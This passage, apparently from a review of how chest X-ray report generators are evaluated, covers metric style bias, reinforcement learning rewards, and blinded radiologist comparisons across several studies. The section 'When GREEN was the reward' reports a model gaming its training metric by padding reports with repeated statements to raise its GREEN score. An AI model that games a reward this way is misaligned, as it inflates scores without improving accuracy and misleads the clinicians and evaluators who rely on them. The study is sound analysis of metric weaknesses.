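A noisy metric can still rank models correctly over thousands of reports, because random errors average out. But if a metric gives higher scores to one writing style, that bias remains, since it affects every report a model writes.

In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) tested whether a report's writing style affects the scores of seven metrics. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then changed a few lines of the rewrite to introduce errors. Each metric scored this faulty version twice, once against the hospital's original report and once against GPT-4's first rewrite. The errors are the same in both comparisons, so a metric that ignored style would give the same score both times.

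The table shows the range of the six hospitals' averages for six of the metrics. Using the original reports, the last column gives the correlation between each metric's ranking and doctors' error counts. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement. For RadCliQ-v1 and FineRadScore, lower scores are better.

| Metric | Score against original | Score against rewritten version | Correlation with doctors |
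|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.69 to 0.74 | −0.48 to −0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.85 to 0.87 | −0.28 to 0.17 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.36 to 0.52 | 0.65 to 0.71 | −0.27 to 0.21 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.83 | −0.06 to 0.45 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | −0.66 to −0.51 | −0.25 to 0.19 |
| FineRadScore | 3.6 to 4.9 | 3.3 to 4.6 | 0.34 to 0.60 |

Only FineRadScore, counted here as the number of lines GPT-4 would correct, gave statistically similar scores in both comparisons at every hospital. All the other metrics gave the same candidate a better score when the reference shared its style. The gaps are larger than they would be for a real model, because each candidate is an edited copy of the rewritten reference and shares most of its sentences. But the same kind of style change occurs when a model trained on one hospital's reports is used at another.

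With 40 reports per hospital, any correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3 could be due to chance, so most of the metrics had no measurable agreement with the doctors at most sites. BLEU-2 tended to give higher scores to reports with more errors. One Australian candidate report had six errors, including a catheter and a chest drain described on the wrong side and a pneumothorax that wasn't there, but its BLEU-2 of 0.42 was almost twice the hospital's average. Another had a single error but scored 0.09 because it added sentences ruling out other abnormalities. Long, detailed reference reports probably leave room for both more errors and more shared words.

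The doctors were an internal medicine specialist and a radiology resident. Each read 120 reports, plus 10 more to check how well they agreed, so most reports had only one reader. Banerjee and colleagues also note that GPT-4 may have added or removed errors when it changed the style, and a clinical expert checked only ten of the rewritten reports.

Jeong and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 on reports from real models. Their method, REREF, keeps the models' reports fixed and rewrites the references to reflect 12 variations in reporting habits. For example, a reference may list every normal structure or only the abnormal findings, use headings or plain prose, name "heart size" and "mediastinal contours" separately or together, or say "enlarged cardiac silhouette" instead of "cardiomegaly". OpenAI's o3 model wrote each version, and a second o3 step rejected any that changed the medical content.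 The team skipped a variation when it would have required inventing information, such as a measurement.

Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. In 92.7% of the pairs, the rewritten report was at least as realistic as the original. They rated 89.4% of the pairs as equivalent and 9.4% as having minor differences that would not affect care. Only six pairs had a major discrepancy.

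Jeong and colleagues then scored nine open models on the four main datasets against both sets of references. Each variation produced 36 changes in average score, one for each combination of model and dataset. They measured the spread of the middle half of these changes and divided it by the standard deviation of the metric's usual scores across the 36 combinations. A metric whose averages all changed by the same amount would get 0, and one whose changes spread as widely as its usual scores would get about 1.

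| Metric | Average over the 12 variations | Most disruptive variation |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

GREEN's sensitivity comes partly from the credit it gives for normal findings, which CRIMSON ignores. In one IU X-ray study, CheXagent missed an old granuloma (a small scar from a past infection) but correctly reported that the lining of the lungs was otherwise normal. Its GREEN score against the original reference was 0.833, consistent with five matched findings and one significant error. When the reference was rewritten to condense the normal findings into a short summary, GREEN's judge no longer counted any of them as a match. The score fell to 0, although the X-ray, the model's report and the missed granuloma had not changed.

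These shifts can change which model ranks first. On MIMIC-CXR with the original references, Libra ranked first by RadCliQ-v1 and was significantly better than CheXOne. When the references condensed the normal findings, CheXOne rose from third to first and Libra dropped to second. Across the 12 variations, CheXOne was significantly better in six, Libra was significantly better in two, and the other four were ties.

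The models' word choices explain some of this. MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on ReXGradient, while MedGemma uses it in 0.7%. When the references combined the heart and the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) into one phrase, MedVersa's RadCliQ-v1 score improved by 0.07 and MedGemma's worsened by 0.13, although neither model had interpreted any X-ray differently.

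REREF used only the Findings section, so a variation that moves a statement into the Impression removes it from the reference and exaggerates the effect. GREEN and CRIMSON ran with small judges of 7 and 4 billion parameters, and other judges might behave differently. REREF also measures stability, not accuracy. Apart from CRIMSON, the only metric whose significant model rankings hardly changed was CheXbert-F1, but it is stable because it ignores most of the report, and CheXbert was among the weakest metrics on ReXVal.

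There is also a good argument for counting style when a hospital tests a model for its own use. Jeong and colleagues point out that following local conventions may be part of a report's quality, so the hospital should use references in its own style. A radiologist who has to reword every draft loses time even if all the findings are right. This argument doesn't apply to public leaderboards, whose references come from many hospitals with different habits. Even for a single hospital, a score that combines wording with missed findings doesn't show which of the two needs fixing. For general comparisons, Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring models against several equivalent references and publishing how much the scores and ranks vary.

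### Training a model on the score

In reinforcement learning, the score for a whole report is called the reward. Any automatic metric can serve as the reward, because the training data contain a reference report for every X-ray.

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several drafts for the same X-ray, and software gives each draft a reward r by comparing it with the reference. The advantage of a draft is its reward relative to the others:

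> advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Four drafts with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 have advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the tokens of the fourth draft more probable and those of the first less probable, with a limit on the size of each update.

The method compares a model's drafts only with one another. If all the drafts miss a small pneumothorax, they all lose the same credit, and the omission has no influence on training. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to report findings it already includes in some drafts, but it is poorly suited to findings it never includes. It also strengthens anything else high-scoring drafts have in common, such as length or phrasing.

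Much of the research is about what to reward in training. *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023) introduced CXRMate, whose reward compares the meaning of two reports using CXR-BERT, a language model for X-ray reports, instead of comparing their RadGraph entities. Its successor, CXRMate-2, also combines reinforcement learning with data from earlier exams. Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues note in the abstract of their 2026 paper, listed in PulseAugur's *CXRMate-2 model generates clinically acceptable chest X-ray reports*, that clinical utility remains uncertain despite rapid progress on automatic metrics.

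*SDR* (2026) uses a reward that measures the distance between two sets of findings, because a right-or-wrong reward suits a question with one answer but not a report with many findings. Partly correct reports get partial credit, and the order of the findings doesn't matter.

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed account of this kind of training, for Microsoft's UniRG-CXR. They began with Qwen3-VL, an open general model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on reports in the usual way. They then applied GRPO, with 16 drafts per exam, in two steps. The first step used this reward:

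> reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph-F1

The weights come from RadCliQ, so this step comes close to training on the default metric of the ReXrank leaderboard. The second step added 0.5 × 1/(errors + 1) to the reward, where "errors" is the number of clinical errors GPT-4 finds when it compares the draft with the reference, a metric called CheXprompt. Correcting the only error in a draft adds 0.25 to the reward, while going from four errors to three adds just 0.025, so the reward favors perfecting drafts that are nearly right over repairing bad ones. The second step also penalized the model for moving too far from the version that the first step had produced.

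Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately on MIMIC-CXR, where the models wrote both Findings and Impression.

| Training | BERTScore | SembScore | RadGraph-F1 | 1/RadCliQ-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Usual training on reports | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Usual training, then reinforcement learning | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

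The combination scored best on every metric, but it also had five passes through the data while the single methods had three. Removing the penalty lowered 1/RadCliQ-v1 by 2.4%, using all the rewards in a single step lowered it by 4.9%, and using only one metric as the reward lowered it by 11.4%. A version that used a language model's judgment as its reward scored 0.77, compared with 1.23 for the full recipe.

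These results mostly show how well the training raised the quantities in its own reward. A more informative experiment left the CheXprompt term out of the reward. The number of clinical errors then fluctuated during training without consistently falling, whereas it fell steadily with the full reward. Training on RadCliQ's components was evidently not enough to make the model's reports more correct, at least by GPT-4's count.

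### When GREEN was the reward

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a clearer case of a score that rose for the wrong reason. They had CheXagent write four reports for each of 80,000 MIMIC-CXR studies, scored the reports with GREEN, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring report for each study. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to make the higher-scoring report more probable relative to the lower-scoring one.

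The preferred reports were only 6.9% longer on average than the rejected ones. After training, the version with the highest GREEN score wrote 140 words per report, up from 56, while the radiologists' references averaged 58. Most of the added text repeated earlier statements in the report, either exactly or in other words.

Under GREEN's formula, repeating correct statements can raise a report's score. A report with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 3/5, or 0.60. If it repeats the three correct statements and the judge counts them again, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, although it contains no new information and both errors remain.

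As a remedy, Hein and colleagues divided GREEN by the report's relative length L, meaning its length divided by that of the reference:

> LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(L, 1)

They used LC-GREEN to choose among the trained versions, but kept using the original GREEN scores to select the training pairs. The chosen version wrote 69 words per report. Its GREEN score still rose from 0.249 to 0.325 (31%), and its LC-GREEN score rose by 21%.

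Hein and colleagues suspected that even this gain might be inflated, so they also used a metric that had played no part in the training. Agreement on disease labels, averaged over four CheXbert F1 scores, rose from 47.9 to 51.4, or 7%. They also trained a version with BERTScore instead of GREEN as the judge. Its GREEN score rose less, to 0.285, but its label agreement rose more, to 53.7. They had not expected this from a general-purpose text metric, and suggest that the GREEN-trained model may have overfitted to GREEN.

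The results for the newer CheXagent-2 are harder to interpret. GREEN rose by 19% and label agreement by 2.4%, while its reports grew from 47 to 61 words. The extra words may have been useful, since they brought the reports closer to the length of the references.

### Telling a better score from a more accurate report

A model can score higher because it is more accurate, reporting more findings that are in the image and fewer that are not. It can also score higher because its reports are longer or closer to the references' style, or because the judge has a weakness. Each of these causes needs a different check.

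When a model is trained to raise a metric, the easiest check on whether a higher score reflects better reports is to measure their length and repetition. Another is to score the model with a metric that was not in the reward and works differently, as Hein and colleagues did with CheXbert. Liu and colleagues point to UniRG-CXR's gain on RaTEScore, which was not in its reward. That is weaker support because RaTEScore compares medical terms, much as RadGraph-F1 does, and RadGraph-F1 was in the reward. Scoring a model before and after training against rewritten references, as in REREF, would show how much of its gain depends on style.

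Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data help for the same reason. Liu and colleagues report that UniRG-CXR beat the previous best model by more than 50% on the IU X-ray leaderboard. When they trained it without the IU X-ray reports, it scored 2.01 on 1/RadCliQ-v1 there, 36% above MedGemma and MedVersa. On a private dataset that no version had trained on, it led MedGemma by 21%. The comparison models differ between tests, but the smaller leads suggest that some of the leaderboard gain came from familiarity with the dataset.

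Questions about an image test a model's interpretation separately from its reporting style. Hein and colleagues gave their models six such tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions about an X-ray. Average accuracy was the same before and after training with GREEN, at 76.0% for CheXagent and 82.2% for CheXagent-2. Hein and colleagues present this as proof that the training did no harm. It also suggests that the models became no better at interpreting X-rays, so the gain in label agreement probably came from reporting more of what they could already recognize.

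The strongest check is to have radiologists judge the reports while viewing the X-ray. Four radiologists (two in the US, one in Canada and one in India) did this for UniRG-CXR and three other models on CheXpert Plus exams. The last three columns show average errors per report. "False statements" are clinically significant findings that contradict the image, and "omissions" are important findings visible in the image but missing from the report.

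| Model | Overall rating (1–5) | Factual accuracy (1–5) | False statements | Omissions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.58 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 3.11 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 3.33 |

UniRG-CXR came first in every column, so its high scores reflect some real quality. But the automatic metric exaggerated its lead. On IU X-ray and the private dataset, RadCliQ-v1 predicts roughly 40% fewer errors for UniRG-CXR than for GPT-5. The radiologists, who read different exams, found 20% fewer significant errors and only 3% fewer errors overall. Their ratings agreed only moderately with one another, with an average correlation of 0.54. In one case, UniRG-CXR mentioned only a small effusion and an opacity, and a radiologist counted six significant omissions. Microsoft's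 blog post *UniRG* describes the model as a research prototype that the company has not validated for clinical use.

The radiologists did not rate a version of UniRG-CXR without reinforcement learning, so their ratings can't show how much of its quality came from that stage. A smaller study, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), has the same gap. Six physicians compared reports from its system, MARL-Rad, with radiologists' reports for 10 MIMIC-CXR images without knowing which was which. Their votes split almost evenly, with a slight preference for the AI. The paper concludes that MARL-Rad's gains are more than overfitting to the metrics, but ten images are too few to support much, and a comparison with radiologists' reports doesn't show what the reward training changed.

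Hein and colleagues compared one model before and after training, but on only three cases, which a single radiologist marked up. In the first case, before training, CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides and described the rest of the lungs as clear. After training with GREEN, it reported the effusions and no longer called the lungs clear. It also used the word "stable" twice instead of once, although it had received no prior exam.

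## Blinded comparisons of AI and radiologist reports

In a blinded comparison, radiologists look at an X-ray and judge an AI report and a radiologist's report on it without knowing which is which. The radiologist's report is usually the one in the patient's record, written during routine work. This design removes two weaknesses of the benchmarks. Raters can see the image, so a model gets credit for a finding that the original report missed. Raters also score the radiologist's report, which shows how much fault they find with everyday radiology.

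### Designs and scales

Researchers choose exams from a hospital's archive, have the model write a report on each one, and show the reports to raters in random order. Raters either see all the reports on one X-ray and rank them (a side-by-side design) or score each report separately (an independent design). Two or three radiologists usually rate every report, and most published percentages are shares of ratings, not of patients. With 478 patients and three raters, for example, each source of reports gets 1,434 ratings.

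The simplest question to ask a rater is which report they prefer. Their preference shows only relative quality, so a poor report can win if the other is worse.

An acceptability scale measures how much revision a report needs before a radiologist could sign it. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, a study from an emergency department in Seoul, uses four levels: not acceptable, acceptable after major revision, acceptable after minor revision, and acceptable as is. Reports in the top two levels count as acceptable under its standard threshold, and only those in the top level do under its strict threshold.

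The American College of Radiology developed the RADPEER scale so that radiologists could check one another's work. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means an unacceptable miss. The letter "a" marks a disagreement without clinical significance and "b" marks a clinically significant one, so the worst grade is 3b.

For an error count, raters mark every wrong statement and every omission, and decide whether each could affect the patient. This takes the longest but gives the most detail.

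The same report can rate better on one scale than on another. For example, the invented candidate A put a small effusion on the right instead of the left. An error count would record one critical error, and a reviewer who thought that nobody should confuse the two sides would grade it 3b. Yet a radiologist could fix it by changing one word, which suggests a minor revision. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater might well prefer candidate A to a report that missed the effusion altogether.

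Blinding can also fail if a report's style reveals its source. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, evaluators struggled to tell reports by the specialist model Janus-Pro-CXR from published ones, but easily recognized those by ChatGPT 4o and the general model Janus-Pro. They gave Janus-Pro-CXR's reports an average quality score of 3.22, compared with 1.70 for ChatGPT 4o and 1.57 for Janus-Pro. The raters' opinion of chatbots may explain some of that gap, though probably not most of it.

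### Early comparisons

Google tested its generalist model Med-PaLM M in a blinded comparison in 2023. Four thoracic radiologists in India ranked four versions of the Findings section for 246 MIMIC-CXR exams, the original and one from each of the model's three sizes. Tu and colleagues report that the 84-billion-parameter version ranked above the original in 40.5% of cases. Only one radiologist ranked each case, and the team left out exams whose reports mentioned earlier exams or several views. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), 16 radiologists compared reports by a model called Flamingo-CXR with the originals, using intensive care exams from the US and inpatient exams from India. Two radiologists judged each case, and at least one preferred the AI report in over 60% of cases. This measure is generous, because if each radiologist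 independently preferred the AI report 37% of the time, at least one of the two would prefer it in 60% of cases, and at least one would prefer the original in 86%. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on MedGemma, raters judged that 73% of the reports by Med-Gemini, Google's 2024 generalist model, would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals or better ones.

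### Normal and abnormal exams

In March 2026, the Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard announced the publication of its generalist model MedVersa in the journal *NEJM AI*. Radiologists had judged MedVersa's reports clinically equivalent to human-written ones in 64% of cases overall and 91% of normal studies. The rate for abnormal studies must therefore be below 64%: about 50% if a third of the studies were normal, and 37% if half were. The automatic comparison in the ReXrank Challenge showed a similar gap between normal and abnormal studies for MedVersa.

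MedGemma also did better on normal studies than on abnormal ones, but the gap was smaller. Experts rated its reports equal or superior to the originals for 68% of normal studies and 49% of abnormal ones. They also thought 81% of its reports would lead to the same or better clinical decisions. In their view, then, many of the reports they rated worse than the originals would not have led to worse decisions.

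### Error counts at the Mayo Clinic

Sharma and colleagues compared MAIRA-X with the original reports by counting errors on 600 Mayo Clinic exams from 2023. Half of the exams matched the expected mix of patients in the intensive care, emergency and inpatient units where the clinic plans to use the model. Every exam in the other half showed at least one line or tube, and the team deliberately included rare and misplaced devices.

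Six senior radiologists and three residents, all from the Mayo Clinic, rated the reports. Two seniors and one resident read each report alongside the current images and any prior ones. They corrected or deleted wrong sentences, added missing ones, and marked each error as clinically significant (critical) or insignificant. Critical errors, such as a missed large effusion or a misplaced catheter, were those that the treating clinician needed to know about and that could affect the patient's safety or care. The team asked the raters to ignore style.

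The team dropped 39 exams with missing or invalid ratings, which left 561 exams and 1,683 ratings of each type of report.

| Measure | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one critical error, after review by senior radiologists | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence that needs correcting | 11.0% | 12.3% |
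| Acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Sentences without errors | 97.7% | 97.4% |

MAIRA-X did slightly worse on every measure. The differences in critical errors and in reports acceptable without changes are larger than chance would explain. The model had all the inputs it was built for, including the Indication and the prior exam.

Sharma and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the two are almost level. But that measure ignores omissions, because a missing sentence cannot count as a wrong one. MAIRA-X trails most on omissions, by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for sentences that need correcting. In the RadMatch audit, the models' main failure on MIMIC-CXR was also leaving findings out. One rated report described a pneumothorax but left out a change in the outline of the heart that could mean the trapped air was pressing on it. The rater counted this as a critical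 omission.

The raters often disagreed. In over 80% of cases with a flagged error, only one of the three raters had flagged it, and this held for both types of report. Residents tended to call more errors clinically significant than senior radiologists did. The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case in which anyone had marked a critical error and decided by majority. This lowered the critical error rate for both types of report, but MAIRA-X's rate went from about 1.5 times the radiologists' rate to about 2.6 times. The first ratings probably included many false alarms for both, which made the two look more alike than they were. The later ratio is uncertain, though, because the rates after review are small.

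The first version of *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* described the user study's results as comparable, but the current version states that AI reports had slightly more critical errors. Even so, four in five MAIRA-X reports needed no changes, and the team presents the model as a source of draft reports that a radiologist checks in full.

### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

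In the Seoul study, one model did better than the radiologists. The study covers 478 adults who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025 and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. CT produces cross-sections of the chest and shows much that a flat X-ray does not, so it provides a check independent of both the original report and the raters' reading of the X-ray.

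Five models each wrote a report from the frontal X-ray alone: the generalists Lingshu, MedGemma and MedVersa, and the specialists MAIRA-2 and AIRead. The Korean company Soombit.ai makes AIRead and has not released it openly. For each patient, three thoracic radiologists rated the five AI reports and the original report in random order, without knowing the source of each.

A hallucination in this study was any information that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, such as a comparison with an earlier exam, a mention of a lateral view, the patient's history, or a measurement. The table gives shares of ratings and median report length.

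| Report source | RADPEER 3b | Acceptable, standard threshold | Acceptable as is | Hallucination | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 32 |

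AIRead received fewer than half as many 3b grades as the radiologists and almost never hallucinated. The other four models received more 3b grades than the radiologists. MedGemma came closest to the radiologists, and was level with them when the team also counted understandable misses (2b).

The only hallucination attributed to the radiologists was a false-positive finding that a rater interpreted as one, so their true rate was zero. MAIRA-2 had the highest hallucination rate, at about one rating in six. Microsoft built it to use prior exams and the Indication, but it received neither. In one case, MedVersa described a conversation with the patient's physician, which no image could show.

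Clear language was a poor guide to accuracy. The language was rated good or excellent in 88% of ratings for both Lingshu and MedVersa, compared with 78% for the radiologists. Yet Lingshu's report on a 26-year-old man with chest pain missed a large pneumothorax. MedGemma reported the pneumothorax but described the compressed lung as a possible tumor, infection, fluid or consolidation. MedGemma scored lowest for clarity (70%), partly because one rater consistently marked down its long lists of possibilities.

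### What the CT scans add

After the ratings, the same three thoracic radiologists divided the CT scans among themselves and recorded which of 15 abnormalities each scan showed. An automatic labeler extracted the same abnormalities from the reports. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding on CT whose report mentions it. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whose report does not mention it. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent.

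| Finding (patients with it on CT) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (257) | 61 / 85 | 78 / 71 | 77 / 48 | 51 / 83 | 39 / 87 | 16 / 89 |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43 / 97 | 68 / 92 | 72 / 75 | 44 / 91 | 48 / 97 | 21 / 90 |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21 / 97 | 37 / 87 | 27 / 83 | 7 / 98 | 4 / 98 | 1 / 99 |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21 / 98 | 87 / 78 | 73 / 81 | 72 / 86 | 69 / 87 | 87 / 62 |

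AIRead's advantage over the radiologists is much less clear when reports are checked against CT than in the ratings. It was clearly better on effusions, finding 51 more than the radiologists with 15 more false positives. It also found 44 more lung opacities, with 32 more false positives. For nodules and enlarged hearts, it found more true cases but made more errors in total than the radiologists because of its additional false positives. Much of the difference therefore comes from AIRead's lower threshold for reporting doubtful findings.

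In an emergency department, a low threshold for reporting findings may be the better policy, because a missed pneumonia can do more harm than an unnecessary CT scan. RADPEER's wording also focuses on misses, so it probably favors a model with a low threshold. This helps explain the good grades of MedGemma, which mentioned an opacity in more than half of the patients who had none.

The radiologists and all the models missed some of the rarer findings. The radiologists and AIRead each reported seven of the nine pneumothoraces, while MAIRA-2 reported five, MedVersa four, MedGemma two and Lingshu none. None of them identified any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs.

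Sensitivities measured against CT are lower than they would be against an expert reading of the same X-ray, because CT can show findings that an X-ray cannot. Fluid around the heart was present in 59 patients, and neither the radiologists nor AIRead reported it in any of them, probably because a small amount is invisible on an X-ray. The labeler also counts any finding left out of a report as missed. A radiologist who notices a slightly enlarged heart in a patient with suspected pneumonia may not mention it, which may explain much of the radiologists' 21% sensitivity for that finding.

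### Harrison.Rad 1 in two outside studies

Outside groups included Harrison.Rad 1, the predecessor of Harrison.Rad 1.5, in two evaluations. Most of the detailed figures come from the model's maker, Harrison.ai.

The *American Journal of Roentgenology* published the first study in 2026. Radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham compared four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays, according to *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* by Seah, chief medical and AI officer of the company that makes Harrison.Rad 1. Seah writes that the radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports and 16% to 57% of the other systems' reports. The 75.5% is the highest of several figures, so the average must be lower.

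Mall and colleagues name the other three systems as Gemini 2.5, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, and add that radiologists at Seoul National University Hospital also took part. Every reader chose Harrison.Rad 1 most often, with shares from 39.2% to 66.5%. With four systems, random choice would give each 25%. Gemini 2.5 was the least popular, at 5.7% to 9.4%. Hallucination rates were 53.8% for MedRAX, 19.3% for MAIRA-2, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1.

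MAIRA-2's hallucination rate is close to the 17.4% in the Seoul emergency study. Two groups of raters, looking at different patients, found hallucinations in roughly one of its reports in five or six, although they may have defined the term differently. Neither of the company's accounts gives a score for radiologists' reports on the same 212 X-rays, so the study ranks the AI systems but does not show how close the best one comes to a radiologist.

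The second evaluation, a challenge that Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran at the College's 2025 annual meeting, does include that comparison. In Health Imaging's *ACR partners to create AI foundational model assessment website*, the College's representative Wald says the organizers have several AI models write reports on chest X-rays that already have a radiologist's report, then present all the reports without naming the source. Any radiologist may join and score them.

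At the meeting, 113 radiologists made 2,840 evaluations of 117 reports, according to a press release on Business Wire. They judged each report's accuracy before the organizers revealed whether a person or a model had written it. They found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports. The trade news site AuntMinnie calls the results preliminary in *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*.

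The challenge collected many evaluations, but they cover only 117 reports, with about 24 evaluations each on average, so a few unusually good or bad reports could shift the percentages noticeably. The raters were also conference volunteers rather than a trained panel. Still, the 14-point gap is large, and it is unfavorable to the company that publicized it.

### Why the results differ

Taken at face value, these studies show AI reports doing better than radiologists' reports in Seoul (for one model), slightly worse at the Mayo Clinic, and much worse at the College's meeting. Several differences in study design could explain why the results vary, and the data allow a partial test of most of them.

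Raters' judgments of the radiologists' own reports varied widely between studies. They found a critical error in 3.0% of ratings at the Mayo Clinic, gave a 3b grade in 13.9% in Seoul, and rejected 20.4% of the human reports at the College's meeting. Raters at the Mayo Clinic considered 84.6% of the original reports acceptable without changes, compared with 43.5% in Seoul. AI error rates therefore cannot be compared across studies. Sharma and colleagues compare MAIRA-X's 4.6% rate of critical errors with Flamingo-CXR's 18%, but they point out that the patients and raters differed and that nobody knows the rate for the original reports in the Flamingo-CXR study. Only the gap between AI and human reports within one study is informative, and even that depends on who wrote the human reports.

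In Seoul, the radiologists' reports were unusually short, with a median of five words. Korean hospitals favor concise reports, and five words leave room for only one or two findings. At the Mayo Clinic, where radiologists also describe normal structures and devices, the human reports had fewer omissions than the AI reports. The brevity of the Seoul reports probably explains much of AIRead's lead. It also weakens the blinding, because a 275-word report clearly did not come from a local radiologist. AIRead's reports, with a median of ten words, were the closest in length to the radiologists'. The Seoul team acknowledges that its raters may have favored the concise style they were used to.

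Inexperience does not explain the radiologists' result. Residents wrote about three-quarters of the original reports, and 13.3% of the ratings of their reports were 3b, compared with 15.8% for board-certified radiologists. On the same patients, AIRead's rates were 5.6% and 4.4%, respectively. However, the board-certified radiologists were working during a nationwide strike by trainees and had to cover the emergency department on top of their usual duties, so their reports may not represent their normal work. On the other hand, some radiologists may have finished their reports after seeing the CT scan, which would have improved them.

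The results also depend on which radiology service the AI is compared with. Northwestern University researchers tested an AI model on 500 chest X-rays from an emergency department, according to MedTech Dive. The AI reports were similar in quality to those of the hospital's own radiologists and better than those of a teleradiology service, whose radiologists read images remotely.

The models often receive less information than the radiologist had. In the Seoul study, they had no clinical history, prior exam or lateral view. The team excluded 19 patients whose original reports mentioned a comparison, which reduced the effect of the missing prior exams, but the models still had no information about why each patient had come. The missing inputs probably hurt MAIRA-2 most, since its scores in Microsoft's own tests fell when inputs it had been trained with were removed. Missing inputs cannot explain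 the difference between the Seoul and Mayo results, though, because AIRead beat the radiologists without any of these inputs and MAIRA-X trailed them despite having all three.

The effect of prompts is harder to assess. In the supplement to the Seoul study, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that they ran Lingshu with its developers' recommended settings. Each model had its own prompt, and none had extra training on the hospital's reports. This is a reasonable way to test a model as a hospital would first encounter it, but a weak result can come from the prompt. A likely example is the length of MedGemma's reports, which were several times as long as the MIMIC-CXR reports it had learned from. A prompt asking for a short report might have improved its clarity and reduced its false positives, or it might have removed the long lists that helped it avoid 3b grades.

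A higher share of normal exams favors the models. The Seoul study included only patients whose doctors had also ordered CT, so they were sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray. Their X-rays had been read as normal in 32.6% of cases, and only 16.3% of their CT scans were normal. The four openly available models would probably have scored higher in a general clinic. MedVersa's 64% rate of clinical equivalence in its developers' study can't be compared directly with its 63.7% acceptability in Seoul, because only the first is based on comparing each report with a human one. The radiologists' acceptability in Seoul was 74.3%, which is 10.6 percentage points higher than MedVersa's.

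The choice of threshold can decide whether a study reports a difference. ReachMD summarizes a study of several patient groups in which thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable under the standard criterion. Under a stricter criterion, the AI reports did worse. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports. MAIRA-X showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 1.6 points for reports free of critical errors and 5.3 points for reports that need no change. In Seoul, however, AIRead scored higher than radiologists at both thresholds.

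Most of these studies involve the model's maker. Harvard researchers developed MedVersa and announced its ratings, and Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built MAIRA-X and ran its evaluation with Mayo radiologists. In the Seoul study, Soombit.ai is among the authors' affiliations, and three of the five authors were the raters. Blinding the raters limits how far an interest in the result could affect their scores, but such an interest could still affect the choice of patients, prompts and thresholds. Soombit.ai's AIRead was the only model in the Seoul study that beat the radiologists, and all four models from other organizations did worse than the radiologists on the main measures. A new comparison by an unconnected group would help, but it would need the makers' cooperation, since Soombit.ai has not released AIRead openly and the Mayo Clinic is not releasing MAIRA-X's weights.

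## Tests of specific failures

Ratings of whole reports show how often a model makes errors but seldom show why. To find the causes, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the training text, the image or the kind of patient, and compare the resulting reports.

### Invented context

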